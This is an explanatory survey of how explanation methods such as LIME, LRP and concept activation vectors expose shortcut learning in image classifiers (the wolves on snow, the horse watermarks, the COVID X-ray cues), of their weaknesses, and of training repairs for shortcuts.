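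LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of patches and records the model's score for each altered picture. It then fits a much simpler model $g$, a weighted sum, by making this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2.$$

Here $z$ is an altered picture, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible, and $f(z)$ is the model's score. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original $x$. The explanation is the few patches with the most important weights in $g$. These weights show how much each patch adds to the score, at least for pictures similar to this one.

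For example, suppose a picture has two patches, an animal and some snow. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 90% when both are visible, 80% with only the snow, 20% with only the animal and 10% with neither. These probabilities equal a baseline of 10%, plus 10 percentage points if the animal is visible and 70 if the snow is. The model's answer therefore depends mostly on the snow.

An explanation can also make a mistake look reasonable. Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", giving that label a probability of 32% and the correct one 24%. LIME's explanation of the wrong label highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

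### Wolves in the snow

To test whether LIME could help people notice a shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that relied on one. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple statistical model that took its inputs from an early layer of Inception. On 60 other pictures, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

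The researchers then showed ten pictures and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations of the classifier's answers.

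| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Both mistakes also suggested that snow mattered, and 12 students had mentioned it before seeing an explanation. Since every student saw a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one too.

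Another of their experiments did include a better classifier, although it used text instead of pictures. Two programs sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first scored 94.0% on test posts but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. It relied on incidental features of the collected posts, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. The second program, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who went by the test score would have wrongly chosen the first program, but most of the online workers who compared the two programs' explanations chose the second, without any expertise in machine learning.

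*LIMEtree* (2020) questions whether snow was important in the husky picture, because LIME's result depends on the colour used to cover hidden patches. However, the model in that paper could also predict "chihuahua", so it was not the wolf-or-husky classifier. That classifier's predictions on the 60 other pictures are evidence of the snow shortcut, and they don't depend on LIME.

### Concept activation vectors

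A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network, but often not which feature of that part. If it highlights the side of a fire engine, the network may be responding to the colour, the ladder or the lettering. A concept activation vector lets an analyst test whether the network responds to one particular concept, such as "red" or "striped".

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to compute a concept activation vector for a concept such as stripes. The analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the signals in one layer. A simple program then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of signals. The vector $v$ is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the signals from the striped pictures.

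To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the analyst takes a picture of a zebra and calculates how fast its zebra score $h$ changes as the layer's signals $a$ move in that direction:

$$S=\nabla h(a)\cdot v.$$

A positive $S$ means that making the signals slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. If $S$ is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept gets a score of 0.9. The concept's score describes a whole category, whereas the gradient, LRP and LIME explain one picture at a time.

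*FastCAV* (2025) compared two ways of finding the concept vectors. With both, "striped" influenced the prediction "zebra", "blue" influenced "police van", and "red" was the most important colour for ladybirds and fire engines. A network that relies on red to recognise fire engines could label a red postman's van "fire engine".

The analyst has to name the concept and find pictures of it, so the method is good for checking a suspicion but can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

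### The watermark on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a small copyright tag near the bottom because they came from the same horse-themed website. The tag went unnoticed for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how LRP revealed that a classifier was using the tag to recognize horses.

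The classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier rather than a deep network. This older design measures edge patterns across a picture, summarises them as a long list of numbers and calculates a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers compared it with a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, using average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing a horse above the others. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the deep network 81.6%.

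The two classifiers' heatmaps were very different for some pictures. In one picture with the tag, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap mostly highlighted the tag in the lower left corner.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to check what the heatmap suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap alone because they show that the tag could change the classifier's prediction.

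The test score hid the problem because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. The Fisher vector classifier was 34 points behind the deep network on dogs and 12 points behind on average, but only one point behind on horses, which in hindsight was a hint. The hint was weak because the two classifiers were also almost level on sofas, for which the study reports no watermark.

The tag can't explain the whole score on horses, since about four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The classifier also used the hurdles at riding events, and it recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

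They suggest two reasons why the deep network, unlike the Fisher vector classifier, avoided the tag. The network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than PASCAL VOC, so it did not have to learn what a horse looks like from PASCAL VOC alone. The Fisher vector classifier summarised fixed regions of each picture separately, so it could easily use a mark that was always near the same corner.

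### Finding strategies in a whole dataset

Looking through thousands of heatmaps one by one takes a long time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can examine a few examples from each. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
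3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

The third step uses a table $W$ with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for each unlinked pair. A second table, $D$, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The program calculates the eigenvalues of

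$$L=D-W,$$

a set of numbers that summarise the pattern of links. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.

If four heatmaps, A, B, C and D, are linked only in the pairs A and B, and C and D, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. If B is also linked to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The second is still small because only one link joins the pairs. Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so the researchers looked for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. They used a rescaled version of $L$ to compare categories of different sizes.

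SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. When the researchers grouped the photographs instead of the heatmaps, the groups reflected colour and scenery, and the tag did not stand out.

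The split between upright and wide pictures also suggests a limitation of SpRAy. It compares where the relevance lies, so a cue that always appears in the same place is easy to find, but one that could be anywhere, such as a collar on a dog, might not form a clear group.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space around wide or tall photographs by copying the pixels at their edges. Around a flying aeroplane, this usually produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps highlighted these strips. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this shortcut.

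They tested this finding by making the pictures square in other ways. Every alternative they tried lowered the average aeroplane score on aeroplane pictures, and strips of random noise lowered it most. Sky-blue strips lowered it much less than strips of a random colour. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips also gave a higher aeroplane score than noise did. The effect was stronger with strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, which makes sense for a cue that resembles sky.

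The strips were only one of the cues the network used. Its heatmaps generally highlighted the body of the aeroplane, and it scored 88.1% on that category. The researchers warn that it might still report aeroplanes when a camera is pointed at an empty sky.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks had learned. Published studies often explained how to build a network but did not supply the trained network. The researchers therefore built hundreds of networks to cover the likely variations, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

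The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. In one typical collection, 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from journal figures and websites, while 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, would also separate patients with the disease from patients without it. The researchers assembled a second collection, from the Valencia region of Spain, in which the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from more similar sources.

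DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks on outside data, without using any explanations. Networks trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collection. On X-rays from the other collection, the AUC fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which collection the networks were trained on. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost between about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

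The researchers then ruled out two other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better on outside data, so the network's size did not cause the drop. The two collections defined a positive case differently, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Shortcuts were now the most likely explanation, but the test scores could not show which shortcuts the network had learned.

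To find shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps with a refined version of the gradient method. This version compares an X-ray with X-rays of patients without COVID-19, averages the gradient at points between them and multiplies that average by the difference in each pixel. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Others highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image, arrows or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

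The researchers also trained a separate pair of networks to redraw X-rays so that COVID-19-negative ones looked positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the letters and the edges of the picture too. The COVID-19 classifiers usually gave the redrawn X-rays the opposite label, so the changes included cues that the classifiers used. The test doesn't show how much each cue mattered.

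Editing X-rays by hand gave clearer answers. In one example, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. To check whether any edit would have this effect, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. The positive X-ray's predicted probability was still almost 99% after the letters were swapped, so they were not the only cue.

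Positive X-rays also tended to show the shoulders nearer the top of the image. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold. The predicted probability was still below 1%, so the position of the shoulders affected the network's prediction but didn't fully determine it.

The investigation also showed that a shortcut can help a network pass an outside test. The difference in the patients' position appeared in both collections, so it could help a network on outside data too. In a separate experiment, networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, performed well on both collections. This shows that such cues are available, but not that the COVID-19 networks used them. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for less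 than half of the COVID-19 networks' performance, but they did not measure how much came from shortcuts that worked on both collections.

Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, said that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only when someone looks at many (University of Washington Allen School, 2021). Alex DeGrave, another researcher, thought that hospitals rarely or never used such networks to diagnose patients, since they normally relied on laboratory tests.

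Some shortcuts have no location for a heatmap to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels brownish photographs "retro". No single patch is responsible, so hiding patches one by one would not explain the answer. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for similar cues in COVID-19 X-rays with networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate a collection's positive X-rays from its negative ones, other networks can use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

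## Do explanations reliably show what a network has learned?

Explanations do not reliably show what a network has learned. Some methods draw almost the same heatmap for a trained network as for one with random weights. Others highlight a watermark whether or not it helped the network in training. An attacker can also change a heatmap without changing the network's answer. Heatmaps have helped researchers find real shortcuts, but they are better for suggesting that a network uses a shortcut than for confirming it.

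### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a heatmap shows what the network has learned, it should change a lot when those weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage they made new heatmaps of the same pictures and measured how similar they were to the originals.

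They also trained small networks on digits and clothing pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. A method that draws the same heatmap for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be showing how the pictures relate to their labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
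| Gradient | Measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the signals of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Traces the gradient back through the layers and drops negative values on the way | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Failed |
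| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies by each pixel's difference from blank | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. With the two mixed methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of randomization, but which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it changed almost immediately. Someone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed that change.

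The outline remains visible because gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0 and the pixels in the strokes are close to 1. Multiplying these values by random numbers leaves the background at 0, so the digit still shows up clearly. In a common kind of network, the basic version of LRP gives the same result as gradient × input, so it has the same weakness.

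Adebayo's group also found that some heatmaps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Someone who sees a neat outline of a bird in a heatmap may conclude that the network relied on the bird, even though the outline came from edges in the photograph.

### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that scrambling the weights should change a heatmap, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in how methods are ranked.

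One problem is that noise scores well. A common measure of similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the variation within each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the maps vary together, and $C$ is a constant. A method that ignored the network and produced new random noise each time would have a $\sigma_{AB}$ of about zero. Its maps would look completely different after scrambling, so it would pass easily. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

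Scrambling a network's later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface cannot affect the answer, whatever the later layers do, so a correct heatmap should leave it dark both before and after the scrambling. ResNets also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder's group randomised one layer of a ResNet, the network's scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a correct heatmap should have changed only a little.

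The methods ranked differently when Binder's group blurred the 30 patches that each heatmap scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient. The group admits that this test is also imperfect, because partly blurred pictures are unlike those the network trained on.

Intact layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation produced the same image of the bird when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. In a picture of a single bird, there is little else for a method to highlight. They used pictures containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation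 and the gradient both passed on these tasks.

A method that fails on one kind of picture may therefore still be useful on another. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, not that the map is right.

### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

Adversarial changes to an image can alter its heatmap without changing the network's label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used nearly the same procedure as projected gradient descent. The difference was that they chose each step to change the heatmap and kept only images that the network still gave the original label. In one case, they changed each pixel value in a photograph of a truck by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network still labeled the image "trailer truck", but the heatmap now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

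One study tested three explanation methods by attacking 512 ImageNet pictures. Even when pixel values were changed randomly by 8 steps, the maps from before and after shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. That measure is strict, though, and random noise changed the overall shape of the maps little. The designed attacks moved the highlighted area much further.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the new heatmap looks like. They searched for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

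$$\|h(x')-h_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the heatmap, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the chosen target, and the second keeps the output the same. In this way they gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. They made another heatmap spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tried six methods, including LRP, on 100 pictures each, and the network's classification never changed.

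They explain this geometrically. All the images that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move an image along this surface without changing the score, and where the surface bends sharply, even a small move turns the gradient in a new direction. On a circle with a radius of 0.1, for example, moving 0.1 along the edge turns the perpendicular by 57 degrees. Smoothing out the bends when calculating the heatmap largely restored the original map and made new attacks harder, but not impossible.

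These attacks used the network's gradients, but the attack in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) needed only the network's outputs and heatmaps, which it requested up to 50,000 times per picture. A company that returns a heatmap with every answer could therefore be giving an attacker enough information to carry out this attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the heatmap may be correct both before and after the attack. The gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one exact picture, and the attack changes that sensitivity. Engineers who check their own network on their own photographs have less reason to worry about attackers than about the possibility that a heatmap for one photograph may not apply to an almost identical one.

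### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such faults by deliberately building shortcuts into networks. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to every training X-ray from one age group. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

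The researchers tested whether a network relied on the tag by pasting it onto X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as using the shortcut if it then moved more than 85% of those X-rays to the age group associated with the tag. The comparison networks moved fewer than 10%.

When a picture contained the tag, the heatmaps of the shortcut networks highlighted it fairly well, but the heatmaps of the comparison networks, which ignored the tag, highlighted it too. On hand X-rays, the shortcut networks' heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match, and the comparison networks' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

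On X-rays without the tag, the two kinds of network often produced rather different heatmaps. But an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its heatmaps with, and they give no sign of the tag because it isn't in the images.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings.

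| What people saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who received no warning never clearly rejected the shortcut network. Those who saw heatmaps rated it a point lower than those who saw only its answers, so the explanations had some value. The only group that rejected the network had received a warning and seen concept scores, which were calculated with concept activation vectors.

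Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain the information even if people can't see it. They trained 200 networks on computer-drawn shapes, 100 with a built-in shortcut and 100 without. Then they trained another program to identify which kind of network had produced a single heatmap. It was right at least 98.7% of the time on one set of shapes and between 72% and 83% of the time on a simpler set, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the picture did not contain the shortcut and the heatmap looked normal to a person.

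However, the program had learned from heatmaps of 140 networks, each labeled by whether it used that shortcut. A hospital that has bought one network has no such labeled collection, and if it had one, it would already know which shortcut to look for.

Explanations have uncovered shortcuts that researchers had not been warned about. Lapuschkin's group discovered one such shortcut, the strips of padding around aeroplanes, by sorting heatmaps from the whole category. They had two advantages over the people in Adebayo's study: the cue appeared in many of their pictures, and a program did the sorting.

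### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The false alarms in Adebayo's study suggest that the watermark in the horse pictures might have appeared in the heatmap even if the network had not relied on it, because watermarks have sharp edges and often stand out from their surroundings.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent white watermark. They made three versions of the collection:

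- Informative: the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Uninformative: it was on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- Absent: no picture had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested with no watermark |
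|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The top row shows that the first kind of network relied on the watermark. Ranking the pictures by the watermark alone would give an AUC of 0.80. The network reached 0.923 by combining the watermark with features of the animal, then dropped to 0.790 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. The network in the middle row performed about equally well on all three tests.

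If heatmaps show what a network has learned, those two networks should have very different heatmaps. To test this, Clark's group made two copies of each of 1,440 test pictures, one with the watermark and one without, and ran five explanation methods on them. They divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that watermark pixels are no more important than the average pixel. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so at a ratio of 2 it receives about 24% of the total importance.

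Here are the average ratios on pictures of dogs for two of the methods and for an edge detector, which uses no network.

| Watermark in training | Integrated gradients, watermark shown | Integrated gradients, no watermark shown | LRP (αβ), watermark shown | LRP (αβ), no watermark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
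| Absent | 2.31 | 1.20 | 2.87 | 1.15 |
| Edge detector, for comparison | 1.58 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

The explanation methods assigned the watermark high importance in every case, and the highest for networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues measured the effect of each factor with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratios that the factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%.

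That last figure makes the heatmaps look slightly worse than they are, because it includes pictures without the watermark, where training can hardly affect the watermark's score. Judging from the study's averages and standard errors, the difference in training would account for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. The heatmaps therefore contain some information about what the network learned, but it is of little use to someone with a single network, who cannot tell whether a ratio of 1.8 is high because of a shortcut or normal for a watermark.

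How colours are stored also affected the result. Clark's group reversed the usual scale, in which 0 is black and 1 is white, and retrained the networks, which performed about as well as before. With two of the five methods, one of them a version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. With integrated gradients, it did so for two of the three kinds of network. This is likely because the methods multiply by the input, the stored pixel values. If two pixels have the same gradient, one stored as 0.9 gets nine times the importance of one stored as 0.1, and reversing the scale reverses their order.

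In a companion experiment with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the brightness of whole pictures instead. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had helped the network tell animals from vehicles.

The conclusion that heatmaps mostly reflect the picture needs qualification. When the watermark appeared on half of the test pictures, the AUC of networks that had never seen one fell from 0.898 to 0.871, so a heatmap that highlights the watermark may correctly show what influenced the answer. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks may also need to detect the watermark to discount it, as Clark and colleagues point out. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the label, so contributions that cancelled out still appeared important.

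They also used one type of small network, a conspicuous watermark and the methods' default settings, so the result may differ for larger networks or fainter cues. Even so, a person who sees a highlighted watermark can't tell from it whether the network has learned a shortcut, because all three kinds of network produced that picture.

### What the edits proved about the horses

The heatmap of the horse picture was not enough by itself to establish the shortcut, but Clark's experiments don't show that it was misleading. It highlighted the tag, while the deep network's heatmap of the same picture highlighted the horse and rider. If the tag had been highlighted only because of its appearance, it should have stood out in both heatmaps. The comparison is still indirect, because the two systems process pictures so differently.

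The edits showed that the classifier used the tag, because removing the tag and pasting it onto another picture both changed the classifier's answer. Neither result depends on a heatmap being right. Adebayo's group likewise pasted in the tag to determine which of their networks used a shortcut, and Clark's group did so by changing which pictures had the watermark. Both groups judged the heatmaps against these interventions.

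A heatmap can give engineers a reason to examine one part of an image more closely, which saves them from editing every part in turn. If it highlights a hospital tag on an X-ray, they can remove the tag and check whether the prediction changes. But a heatmap that highlights only the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the network might be relying on sharpness or contrast, or on a cue that doesn't appear in the X-rays they examined.

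Edits can also mislead, because pasting anything onto a picture may disturb a network, as the watermark disturbed networks that had never seen one. The direction of the change helps to identify a learned shortcut, which should push the answer towards one label in picture after picture, while a disturbance could push it towards any label. Engineers can also compare the edit with others of the same size, as DeGrave's group did by swapping random patches between chest X-rays.

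Even a well-controlled edit shows only that the cue can change the network's answer. To measure how much of the network's accuracy depends on the cue, engineers need a test set in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label, like the one on which the cat-and-dog network's AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790.

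## Do explanations help to make networks more robust?

Explanations can help engineers correct a network's reliance on a shortcut they have already identified. In a 2026 comparison on small image collections, repairs based on explanations mostly worked better than other repairs, although the best explanation-based repair made one network worse on the group of images it handled least well. There is little evidence that such repairs prepare a network for changes nobody has identified, and even less that they protect it against attacks. Training a network to resist attacks makes its gradients easier for people to read, but it doesn't make the network sort pictures into categories as people do.

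### Penalising the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built an explanation into the training itself. Someone first marks the pixels in each picture that should not matter, such as a watermark. The network then trains on a loss that includes a penalty for depending on those pixels:

$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

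The first part is the usual loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to label $k$ for picture $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In the second part, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is an input gradient, much like the one in a saliency map, so the penalty is large if changing a marked pixel would change the network's output. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full formula also has a standard term that keeps the network's weights small.)

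One test of this used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the square's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a square of brightness 180 and every 7 had one of brightness 80. In the test pictures, the brightness was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

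People may not have to mark every picture. In another experiment, which used tiny coloured patterns, marking 50 of the training pictures (0.2%) was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some marked pictures.

This repair suits a watermark or a hospital tag, which has a definite location. It is much harder to use against a colour cast, which affects the same pixels the network needs to recognise the object. Ross and colleagues also warn that a far too strong penalty makes the network perform no better than guessing.

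### Suppressing a direction inside the network

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods act on a network's internal signals instead of the pixels of the input image. They use a concept activation vector, which shows whether a network responds to a concept such as stripes or, in this case, the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe several versions and test two in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

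The projective version, P-ClArC, changes the signals $a$ in one layer to

$$a'=a-(v\cdot a-v\cdot z)\,v.$$

The vector $v$ has length 1 and points in the direction of the shortcut, and $z$ is the average signal along $v$ for pictures without the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is a watermark, $z$ is 1, and a picture with the watermark has a signal of 11. The program subtracts $10v$ to bring the signal down to 1. It sets the signal to 1 for every picture, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell pictures apart.

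The other version, RR-ClArC, leaves the signals unchanged and trains the network further with a penalty of $(\nabla h(a)\cdot v)^2$, where $h$ is the network's output. This applies the idea of Ross's group to a concept instead of marked pixels, so it can handle a colour cast.

Both versions need an accurate $v$. If the direction for "watermark" overlaps with the direction for "smile", suppressing the watermark also removes some of the evidence for a smile.

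### Relabelling altered pictures

In 2023, Sidney Bender and colleagues introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds new pictures to the training set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further.

A counterfactual explanation is a picture altered slightly, in a way that a person can see and understand, so that the network gives a different answer. An adversarial example also changes the network's answer, but its alterations usually mean nothing to people. CFKD uses a diffusion model, a program that generates realistic pictures, to avoid such meaningless alterations.

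Suppose a network has learned to recognise smiles from a watermark, because most of the smiling faces in its training set have a bold one. The repair works as follows:

1. The program takes a picture of an unsmiling face and alters it until the network's answer changes to "smiling".
2. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, decides whether the altered face really is smiling.
3. If it isn't, for example because only the watermark has become bolder, the program adds the picture to the training set with the label "not smiling".
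4. The network trains on the enlarged set.

The new picture shows an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare in the original data. The teacher needs to know what a smile looks like but doesn't need to know about the watermark in advance. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the changes are meant to be visible and realistic.

Bender and colleagues tried several teachers on a simple artificial task. A person, a network trained on unbiased data, and a program that could identify which part of the picture mattered all improved the network. A teacher that answered at random left the network performing no better than chance, so the improvement came from the information the teacher provided and not merely from more pictures.

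The program that alters the pictures matters just as much. On pictures of tissue samples, CFKD raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with the group's own program, while three other programs left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

### Two repairs without explanations

Other repairs divide the training pictures into groups according to both the label and the shortcut. The faces would form four groups, smiling or not, each with a bold or a faint watermark. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a very small group hardly affects. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

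$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, with the worst group $g$ in place of the worst perturbation.

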